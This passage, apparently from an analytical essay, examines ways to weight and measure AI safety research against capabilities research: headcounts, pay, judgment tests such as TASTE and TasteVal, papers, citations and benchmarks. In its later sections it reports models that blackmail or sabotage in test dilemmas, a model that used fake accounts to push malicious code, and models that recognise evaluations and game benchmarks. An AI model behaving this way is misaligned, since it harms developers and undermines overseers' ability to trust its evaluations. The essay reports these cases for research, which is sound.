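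The two measures also rank the four models differently. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but comes third on the index. Mertens and colleagues, who excluded o1 because it is a reasoning model, used GPT-4.5 as the endpoint of their frontier comparison. A different measure would have changed which model counted as the frontier, and probably how much of the progress they attributed to compute.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the progress in downloadable reasoning models is not captured by perplexity. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). So about half of the measured progress would have continued without any improvement in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

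Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one can't be compared with a loss of 0.8 at the other. Only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan adds that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Pachocki and Kaplan were arguing about how to limit AI development, but anyone trying to measure researchers' productivity has to choose between the same metrics.

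### No long record for safety

Safety research doesn't yet have even a disputed series of this kind. Repeating the chip study for safety would require a measure that kept the same meaning over many generations of models, and weaknesses in the available tests make this difficult. Companies have only begun to publish some of the relevant figures. In September 2026, Anthropic released measurements that include how well it can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do, but these cover only one company at one point in time. If Anthropic keeps publishing them using the same definitions, researchers could eventually compare changes in oversight with the effort that went into it.

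Until then, nobody can estimate φ for safety research, and the expected rate of progress depends heavily on it. If the number of safety researchers keeps growing by 21% a year, the long-run formula gives progress of about 160% a year if safety research resembles chip design, and about 6% a year if it resembles the US economy as a whole.

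## Adjusting inputs for quality

Since researchers differ so much, an obvious remedy is to stop counting each of them as one. A quality-adjusted input gives each researcher a weight q, an estimate of how much that person will achieve, and adds up the weights:

quality-adjusted input = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

If every weight is 1, this is just the headcount. The analyst has to set the weights before seeing the results, because weights based on this year's results would only restate them. Replacing the headcount in this way splits the productivity ratio into two parts:

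output ratio = headcount ratio × ratio of average weights × ratio of output per unit of weight

The analyst estimates the second term, and the third remains unknown. The estimate helps only if a weight of 2 means the same thing in both fields. If safety and capabilities researchers each rated their own colleagues and set their field's average to 1, the second term would always be 1, and the adjusted comparison would be the same as the headcount comparison.

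### Wages as weights

Economists have weighted workers like this for decades. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, wanted to know why economic output grows faster than the labor and capital that produce it. Other economists had called the unexplained part "The Measure of Our Ignorance". Jorgenson and Griliches proposed that it would almost disappear if economists measured inputs and outputs accurately. For labor, this meant weighting each type of worker by its share of total wages:

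growth of labor input = sum over types of worker of (share of total wages × growth in hours)

Suppose a lab has 80 junior researchers paid $500,000 each and 20 senior researchers paid $2 million each, so each group receives half of the payroll. Over a year, the number of juniors grows by 10% and the number of seniors by 40%. Headcount rises by 16%, but labor input weighted by pay rises by 25%. If both groups had grown by 16%, the two measures would agree. A headcount trend therefore needs no quality adjustment while the mix of researchers stays the same, however unequal they are.

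The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes this correction routinely. It sorts workers by age, education and sex, finds each group's median hourly wage, and weights the groups' hours by their shares of total wages. The difference between weighted and unweighted growth, 9 percentage points in the example, measures the change in what the bureau calls "labor composition".

The method assumes that workers' relative pay equals their relative marginal product. A worker's marginal product is the output added by one more hour of their work. The usual justification is that if four juniors achieved more than one senior for the same money, employers would hire juniors instead until the advantage disappeared. Jorgenson and Griliches acknowledge that they count only private benefits and do not try to measure benefits to society where these differ. Private and social benefits probably differ a lot for AI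 safety. Preventing a disaster helps many people who never pay the company, so the company has little reason to include that benefit in salaries. Wage weights could therefore undervalue safety research even if every employer paid its staff what they were worth to it.

### What companies could report

Applying the wage method to AI labs would require figures that companies rarely publish. Chan and colleagues include many of them in the metrics they propose for tracking the automation of AI research. Companies would report the number and seniority of researchers in each team, excluding business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. They would also report how performance varies between researchers, estimated from salaries, compute budgets, goals met or code commits.

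Two further metrics cover the rest of research input. One is how compute is divided among activities such as pretraining, experiments, the company's own AI agents and customers. The other is the capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all research and development spending. Chan and colleagues intend both as signs of automation. They give the headcount metric more purposes, including tracking how fast safety progresses relative to capabilities, but they don't propose weights for counting researchers.

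A breakdown by team would still settle many disputes about headcount, such as whether OpenAI has 15 safety researchers or 200. The performance estimates are less promising. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may miss the most important contributions, that it is hard to credit individuals for joint work, and that a researcher may seem unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough.

Each measure has problems as a weight. Commits count activity, and AI tools have increased them far more than software releases. Companies can adjust goals for difficulty, but someone has to judge the difficulty, and safety and pretraining teams would probably have different judges. Compute budgets at least reflect a manager's opinion of whose experiments deserve chips, but an analyst who weights researchers by their compute and then adds compute as a separate input counts the same chips twice.

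The capital share is also ambiguous. If a lab spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on compute, its capital share is 70%. Doubling the compute spending raises the share to 82%, whether the lab uses the added compute for research agents, uses it for larger training runs, or wastes it. A rise in chip prices would have the same effect. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the division of compute, which would separate spending on agents from spending on training. But they caution that companies may classify their compute differently, and that outsiders would find it hard to verify any of these figures.

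### Superstar pay

Of these measures, salaries come closest to the economists' method, and companies already have the records. But pay can greatly exaggerate differences in ability. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at roughly $50,000 for a postdoc, about $1 million for a typical researcher at a leading lab and more than $30 million for a star. It argues that such gaps could arise even if the stars were only slightly better.

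The argument applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", which depends on two conditions. One person's work has to reach a large market, and a larger number of slightly worse people must be a poor substitute for the best one. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do, and their pay is more unequal. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the occupation's median, compared with 1.4 times for a truck driver.

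AI research appears to meet both conditions too. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so one improvement reaches all those users. Labs can run only a limited number of large experiments, so they want the best person to choose them. Suppose a lab's model brings in $10 billion a year, and the lab needs one person to lead a project. The best candidate would raise revenue by 1% and the second best by 0.9%. The lab should be willing to pay the best candidate up to $10 million a year more, although that person is only 11% better. If revenue doubled, the extra pay could double too, even if the candidates were the same.

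Competition could widen the gap further. Epoch AI points out that if labs believe they are racing for an enormous prize, even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a great deal. Pay would then partly reflect the size of the prize.

Suppose one team has nine researchers paid $1 million each and a star paid $30 million, while another has ten researchers paid $1 million each. Weighted by pay, the first team counts 3.9 times as much as the second. The true ratio depends on how much the star achieves.

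| Star's output, relative to a colleague | True ratio of the teams' output | Ratio by headcount | Ratio by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 30 times | 3.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Weighting researchers by pay gives the right answer only if the star achieves 30 times as much as a colleague. The plain headcount has a smaller proportional error unless the star achieves more than about 11 times as much.

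The table probably undervalues stars who direct other people's work. If the star has twice the research taste of the others and chooses half of the team's experiments, the true ratio is 1.5 to 1, still far below 3.9. It's hard to say how large the difference in ability usually is. Epoch AI doesn't know of a good way to measure researcher quality and doesn't rule out that stars are much better than their colleagues.

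The official labor statistics avoid most of this problem by using the median wage of large groups. If all ten members of the star's team belonged to one group, the group's median wage would be $1 million and the two teams would count equally. That is nearly right if the star is twice as productive, but only because the method ignores differences within a group, which a quality adjustment for research is meant to capture.

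Pay can also distort trends. If the star's salary rose to $100 million, the team's payroll would grow from $39 million to $109 million with the same people doing the same work. An analyst who measured research input by total payroll would record 179% growth. Jorgenson and Griliches's index would not change, because it counts only growth in hours.

### Good researchers who cost less

Pay weights err in the other direction by undercounting people who accept less money than they could earn elsewhere. Some safety researchers do this because they care about the work. If ten of them each accept $700,000 when they could earn $1 million in capabilities research, pay weights count them as seven capabilities researchers. The undercount grows with the amount of pay people give up for a field's mission.

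The effect could be larger outside the companies. Suppose all 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count are equally good, but the 85 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earn $1 million each and the other 515 earn $200,000 each. Weighting by pay would count them as 188 researchers at company rates. If one of the 515 joined a company, that person's weight would rise fivefold.

Part of that increase could be real, because a researcher who moves to a company may get far more compute and achieve more with it. The new salary may then reflect the compute as well as the person, which is another reason not to treat pay as a measure of ability. An analyst can't tell from a salary how much of it pays for skill, how much reflects the employer's compute and market, and how much pay the researcher gave up for the mission.

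### Rating research proposals

If pay is unreliable, researchers could instead assess one another's judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well this works for safety research in *TASTE*, to find out whether AI models could do it. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and had Claude write 135 research proposals for them to assess. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

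Before discussion, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence, but was 42% at medium confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance.

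The 53% is slightly less discouraging than it looks. Suppose every pair has a better proposal and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 53% then corresponds to an a of about 62%. But a small change in the agreement rate changes this estimate a lot, and people who follow the same mistaken fashion will agree without being right.

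The 77% describes how well a group of researchers predicted a colleague's firm preferences in clear cases, so it isn't a quality weight for any individual researcher. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, and someone with an unusual but correct view would score badly. In the recorded discussions, misreading a proposal explained 17% of disagreements, and those are easy to fix. But more careful scoring wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of importance, tractability and novelty.

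The test would also need to be much longer to rank individuals. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on one person's score is about 9 percentage points. If two researchers' true rates were 77% and 70%, the worse one would score higher about one time in seven. Even these estimates assume the pairs are independent, but some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

The comparison between AI models, at 60%, and people, at 77%, is not straightforward. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the test's creators agreed it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to reward the proposal that answered it more directly,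 although the instructions had told them not to.

TASTE also covers only safety. Without a matching test for capabilities researchers, its scores can't show whether one field has better judgment than the other.

### Running experiments well

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgment by results instead of opinions. Each of its eight tasks is a small AI research project with a numerical score, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The participant, a person or an AI model, proposes experiments and interprets them. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code to isolate judgment from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

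The measure is a compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach that score ÷ compute the model needs

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The study had 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chips, and an expert's cost $9,123.

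This multiplier fits directly into the formula for research effort, unlike a score from 1 to 5, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. For a team with 100 units each of compute and labor and equal weights, a multiplier of 2.3 raises effective compute to 230. Research effort then rises by 39% if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, and by 58% if it is 2. Multiplying the whole team's output by 2.3 would greatly overstate the gain.

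This comes closest to a usable weight, but it can't yet be used to weight people. Jaffe and Sherburn used the experts to set a standard and didn't give each expert a multiplier. The experts also worked on different tasks, and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a single attempt is weak evidence of a person's overall ability. Having all 600 safety researchers attempt all eight tasks would cost about $44 million at the experts' average cost. It would take each researcher 13 weeks at the median of 67 working hours per attempt.

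The standard is also higher than a typical expert's performance. If experts' taste varied as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the best of three experts would typically have about 1.4 times the median expert's taste. Opus 5.5's multiplier would then be about 3.3 relative to the median expert, before allowing for luck.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may matter most. It also rewards fairly modest ideas. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify the final submissions by originality, 72% of the human submissions were new combinations of known methods and 20% followed existing recipes. No submission, human or AI, contained a component that was new to the literature. An idea like the Transformer would have been hard to recognize with one chip and 40 hours.

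Safety research often lacks the kind of clear score that TasteVal provides. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a score existed but not how it worked. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this version. Still, the result suggests that a researcher's weight on well-measured problems may not carry over to poorly measured ones. The same TASTE creator also called it uncertain whether good taste on problems with checkable answers extends to problems without them.

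A headcount omits research done by AI agents. TasteVal does supply a weight for them, but that weight changes quickly. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, a weight fixed in January would be too small by a factor of 16 the following January. Jaffe and Sherburn also used the same experiments to compare final scores, ignoring how quickly participants reached them. By that measure, the leading models' performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, or grown 1.8-fold a year.

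An earlier test, TastyBench, needs no new experiments or expert panel. A model reads short descriptions of pairs of published papers and picks the one it predicts will do better, and the test scores its choices by how quickly the papers gained citations. Leading models in late 2025 did poorly. Human researchers could take the same test, but many would recognize the papers, and it would reward them for predicting popularity. All 38 papers also concerned one way of improving models' reasoning, so the test doesn't cover safety research.

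### What good weights would repair

Even with better tests, weights would predict individual results imperfectly. How much they help depends on r, the correlation between a person's weight and the logarithm of that person's output. If output is lognormal and the weights are as accurate as r allows, the typical error for a team of n people, as a share of average team output, is:

error = √((e^(s²) − e^(r²s²)) / n)

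At r = 0, this is the error from using headcount alone. The table uses s = 1.

| Correlation r | 5 researchers | 30 researchers | 600 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (headcount) | 59% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 13% | 3% |

A moderately good quality weight hardly improves predictions for a small team, and a large field has little error from quality differences to remove. In Sinatra and colleagues' model of citations, even knowing a scientist's personal factor exactly would give a correlation of only about 0.43 for a single paper, because luck matters so much. Over a whole career, personal differences, including in the number of papers written, would give a correlation of about 0.96. Weights are therefore much better for predicting what a group will achieve in a decade than in the next year.

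Weights are most useful when two fields attract different people. In the earlier hiring example, where one field took the top tenth of candidates by a signal with r = 0.5 and the other hired at random, headcounts were off by a factor of 2.2, and averaging does not remove that error. Weights based on the same signal correct it completely, even though they predict individuals poorly. If employers also know things about candidates that the analyst doesn't, the weights correct only part of it. Correcting this kind of error is the best argument for quality adjustment, but it requires a signal that means the same thing in safety and capabilities, and neither pay nor the existing tests of judgment provide one.

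Adding up quality weights also fails when one person's contribution depends on who else is on the team. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star would learn something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because both learn from the same two. With weights of 3 and 2, two very good researchers would count as 4, more than the star's 3, but they would learn less. No single weight is right for a research lead everywhere either, because the lead's contribution depends on how many people's experiments they choose.

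Quality weights also don't correct for duplicated work. If two excellent teams pursue the same idea, high weights for both overstate how productive the overlapping work is. Compute must be measured separately. The breakdown that Chan and colleagues propose would show how much compute each activity receives, but an analyst would still have to guess how well people can make up for a shortage of chips.

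Quality weights also don't measure how hard the remaining problems are. Bloom and colleagues gave more weight to better-paid researchers in their count of chip researchers and still found an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

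## Weighting inputs by their results

If nobody can rate researchers reliably in advance, an analyst could wait to see what they achieve. An output-linked weight values each input by the results it has produced, such as citations or methods that companies have adopted.

The method has a logical problem. Suppose group i has Nᵢ researchers and a measured output of Yᵢ. Its weight is its output per person, Yᵢ/Nᵢ, so the weighted input is:

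sum of Nᵢ × (Yᵢ/Nᵢ) = sum of Yᵢ

When each group's headcount is weighted by its output per person, the headcounts cancel and the total equals the groups' combined output. If a census missed half of a group's staff, the group's weight would double and the total wouldn't change. Weighted input always matches output perfectly, so the match isn't evidence that input predicts output. The total is a fair summary of what happened, but an analyst could calculate it from output alone.

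### Testing weights on a later period

Weights can predict output if the analyst calculates them from one period and applies them unchanged to the next period's headcounts. They are useful if the weighted headcounts predict the next period's output better than the unweighted headcounts do.

Suppose three teams have 10 people each. In the first year, Team A produces 40 units of output and Teams B and C produce 10 each. The average is 2 units per person, and the weights are 4, 1 and 1. Team B then doubles its staff.

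| Team | Staff, year 2 | Forecast from headcount | Forecast from weights | Forecast from half-weights | Actual output, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Average error | | 9.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | |

The weights predict better than the headcount here, but they overshoot because part of Team A's first-year lead was luck. The half-weights, which put each team midway between its own rate and the average of 2, predict best.

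The longer differences between teams last, the less the weights should move toward the average. Let k be the correlation between teams' output per person in one period and in the next, and suppose the average and spread stay the same. Shrunken weights keep only a fraction k of each team's distance from the average. The table gives expected squared errors, scaled so that the headcount forecast's error is 1.

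| Forecast | Formula | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full weights | 2(1 − k) | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shrunken weights | 1 − k² | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Full weights predict better than a headcount only if k is above 0.5. Shrunken weights are never worse on average, but the analyst has to estimate k from earlier periods too, because choosing the k that best fits the second year would make the method circular again.

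In research, the correlation between past and future results, k, doesn't always reach 0.5. In Sinatra and colleagues' model of citations, luck matters so much that the log impacts of two papers by the same scientist have a correlation of only about 0.18. Weighting scientists by the impact of their last paper would therefore predict the impact of their next one worse than treating them all as equal. When the average of five papers is used to predict the average of the next five, k just passes 0.5, but people early in their careers often don't have five papers.

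Even weights that pass this test may only predict future scores on the same measure. If citations follow fashion, researchers who were fashionable last year will probably get more citations this year. A stronger test compares the weights with an independent measure of how valuable the research was.

### Patents

Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, studied patents on CT scanners and estimated how much buyers gained as the machines improved. Simple patent counts closely tracked companies' research spending but tracked those gains poorly. Counts weighted by the citations each patent later received tracked the gains much better. The simple count was therefore mostly another measure of input, even though patents look like output.

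Later work used stock prices as the independent measure. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, found that one more citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3% higher. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, valued each patent by how its owner's share price reacted to news of it. Patents that investors valued more also tended to receive more citations afterward.

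This is good evidence that weights based on results can work, but it relied on prices that reflect the value of the work. Hospitals pay more for a better scanner, and investors pay more for a company with a valuable patent. AI safety lacks such prices, since share prices and salaries leave out the benefits of safety research to people who never pay for it. The citations also arrived years after the patents, so they are useful for studying the past but too late for a forecast needed now.

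### Publications from three companies

Publications are the simplest output to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026, Lennart Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index began only in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

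People Finke knew generally ranked Anthropic above OpenAI and DeepMind for its commitment to safety. But the safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had edged up. Finke suggested that Anthropic's reputation came mostly from around 2023, but he allowed that its product teams might just have started to publish more. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke thought the study's biggest fault was that it counted every item equally, even though a post on a company's front page is quite different from an entry in an index of papers.

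Readers found more serious faults. One replied to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on the Alignment Science Blog, a separate site that Finke's program had missed. If Anthropic's safety researchers moved their posts there over time, the safety share on the main site would fall even while their research grew. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog.

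Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, while all three companies leave most of their work on making language models more capable unpublished. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months. The reader replied that leading labs rarely share such research at all.

The effect of selective publication is easy to calculate:

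published ratio of safety to capabilities = true ratio × (share of safety work published ÷ share of capabilities work published)

Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects, and publishes 50% of the safety projects and 5% of the capabilities projects. Outsiders see 50 safety papers and 45 capabilities papers, so safety seems to be 53% of the company's research when it is 10%. If the company then publishes 10% of its capabilities projects, safety's apparent share drops to 36%, even though the research hasn't changed. Anthropic's decline could have a similar cause, and we can't tell from published titles whether it does.

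### Safety's share of conference papers

Conference papers go through the same selection regardless of who wrote them. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (excluding NeurIPS 2026). A language model classified all 55,794 papers by title and abstract. It put work on fairness and truthfulness in other categories, so a broader definition of safety would give a higher share.

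The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999 in seven years, nearly doubling every year. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated, the technical safety workforce would have grown only 3.8-fold in that time. Measured by papers per person, safety researchers would have become 29 times as productive.

They almost certainly hadn't, because most of the papers came from people outside the headcount. Dividing the papers by that headcount therefore doesn't measure productivity. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a known link to a safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text in 2026.

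Weighting by papers would also rank research topics strangely. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, while control (limiting the harm a model can do even if its aims are bad) accounts for 9. Much safety research appears instead in preprints, reports and blog posts, which would get no weight.

### Citations and adoption

Citations distinguish important papers from trivial ones, but they are hard to compare between fields. If papers in a field cite only each other, the average paper receives about as many citations as the average reference list contains, with an adjustment for growth. Total citations therefore rise with the size of the field. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average corrects for differences in citation rates, but the average paper in each field then scores exactly 1, so comparing the fields' totals amounts to counting their papers.

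Citation counts also favor safety research that is useful outside safety. Safety papers were a twelfth of those accepted in 2026, so a safety paper that also helps other machine-learning researchers has about twelve times as many potential citers as one that interests only safety researchers. Citations also take time to accumulate, and about 43% of the safety papers accepted since 2019 are from 2026, so they have had almost no time to collect any.

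Weighting research by its adoption in deployed systems works tolerably well for capabilities, at least where companies describe their models, because a company has to pay for whatever it uses. Barnett's list of 36 pretraining innovations, for example, came from two open models. Adoption works less well for safety because it favors methods that are cheap or that also improve the product. If a team finds that a model is too dangerous to release and the company withholds it, there is no deployed system to count. A method for controlling much more capable models may also have no users yet.

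### Safety scores that track capability

The most direct way to weight a project is by its measured effect on models. For capabilities, researchers can measure how much computation an idea saves or how much it raises a score, though they disagree about which score to use. For safety, they would need tests that actually measure safety.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks did this. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests, into one number that captured 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this number and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

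| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on hard questions | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
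| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behavior in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For the benchmarks in the top four rows, a developer could probably improve a "safety" score just by training a larger model. TruthfulQA's correlation with training compute alone was 83%. An analyst who weighted safety teams by these scores would credit them with gains that came from capabilities research and spending on chips.

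The negative correlations cause the opposite mistake. If models become more sycophantic as they become more capable, a team that keeps sycophancy from rising has achieved something, but it gets zero weight because the scores before and after are the same.

The choice of metric can determine the result even for a single property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20%. The Brier score is useful for comparing calibration methods on the same model, but across models it mostly measures differences in accuracy.

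BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Performance on the clear questions is 77% correlated with capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other prominent developers have presented those scores as a safety result.

The high-correlation properties may still matter for safety, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. Supporters of alignment research can also reply that they worry about rare failures that will persist as models improve. Ren and colleagues answer that, if so, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture those failures. That seems right, and it leaves the analyst without a weight for the work these supporters consider most important. The models in the study are also old, so the exact correlations have probably changed.

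### Good scores and bad audits

Comparing versions of the same model, with and without a particular kind of training, avoids most of this confusion. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of additional data and measured how often each one misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research.

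| Additional training data | Misbehavior in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About as many tokens, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas themselves | about 1% |

The last two data sets are equally good by this test, but they differed on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on the audit's measures, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall result of the models compared.

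A weight based on one set of evidence has to be confirmed by other evidence. The audit provides that check here, as the later period did in the example of the three teams. Relying on the test alone would have meant giving full credit to work that Kutasov and colleagues consider risky because such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

Weighting by adoption would have misled an analyst too. Anthropic used the dilemmas resembling the test to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas.

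Kutasov and colleagues chose older models partly because those models could not have read about the test. Newer ones may recognize it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations and 20% of tests it doesn't recognize, but never in tests it does recognize. If it recognizes 10% of tests, its measured rate is 18%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is 4%. The safety team would appear to have removed more than three-quarters of the problem, even though the successor misbehaves just as often in real situations.

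XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference. Based on the same scores, the training team would get a large weight if training explains it, but perhaps none if awareness does.

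Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

### Low risk without much safety research

An analyst could ignore the tests and judge safety research by how much danger the models pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

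Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed judgment and not a measurement. Still, it shows why a good outcome is weak evidence of safety output. In simplified form:

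risk = chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that it tries × chance that safeguards fail

| | Able | Tries | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if the model were certainly able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, little safety work | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Strong model, good safety work | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

The two models in this invented example are equally dangerous today. Weighting by outcomes would give their safety teams the same credit, although one team has achieved far more and the difference will matter as soon as capabilities improve. Anthropic's own argument relies partly on limited capability. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

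A bad outcome is just as hard to interpret. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report. Weighting by outcomes would give Anthropic's safety researchers negative output between February and July, even if their work kept the risk from rising further. The right weight would be how much their work reduced the risk, but nobody can observe what the risk would have been without it.

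### Credit for work that advances both fields

Some research, such as training on human feedback, changes both safety and capabilities. Crediting it entirely to the researcher's field is simple but mismeasures output, because a safety team can make a product more useful and a capabilities team can make it safer. Splitting the credit equally between the two fields is no more accurate.

A better method gives every researcher two weights, one for safety output and one for capabilities output. Suppose each of 10 safety researchers produces 3 units of safety and 2 of capabilities, and each of 100 capabilities researchers produces 0.1 units of safety and 5 of capabilities. A unit of safety isn't comparable to a unit of capabilities.

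| | Safety output | Capabilities output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 safety researchers | 30 | 20 |
| 100 capabilities researchers | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 40 | 520 |

A quarter of the safety output comes from capabilities staff, whom a safety headcount excludes. If the capabilities staff doubled, safety output would rise by 25% with no new safety researchers. Someone who thinks faster capabilities progress makes the world less safe would also want to subtract something for the 20 units of capabilities in the top row. If a unit of capabilities cancels more than 1.5 units of safety, the safety researchers do more harm than good. Their results can't determine how much safety a unit of capabilities cancels, so people who agree on every figure in the table could still disagree about whether the team's weight should be positive.

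The weights may also depend on events after the research ends. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that find weaknesses in software, which help both the people who fix the software and the people who attack it. The same discovery could have a positive safety weight if companies use it to fix their software before harmful uses spread, and a negative one if criminals use it first.

### Results that arrive late

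Delays between research and its results bias the weights even when the measure of output is good. Suppose safety research takes five years to show results and capabilities research takes one. If the safety staff grows by 21% a year, it is now 2.6 times as large as the staff that produced today's results. Dividing those results by today's staff understates productivity by that factor. With 35% annual growth and a one-year delay, the error for capabilities is only a factor of 1.35. Relative to capabilities researchers, safety researchers would look about half as productive as they are.

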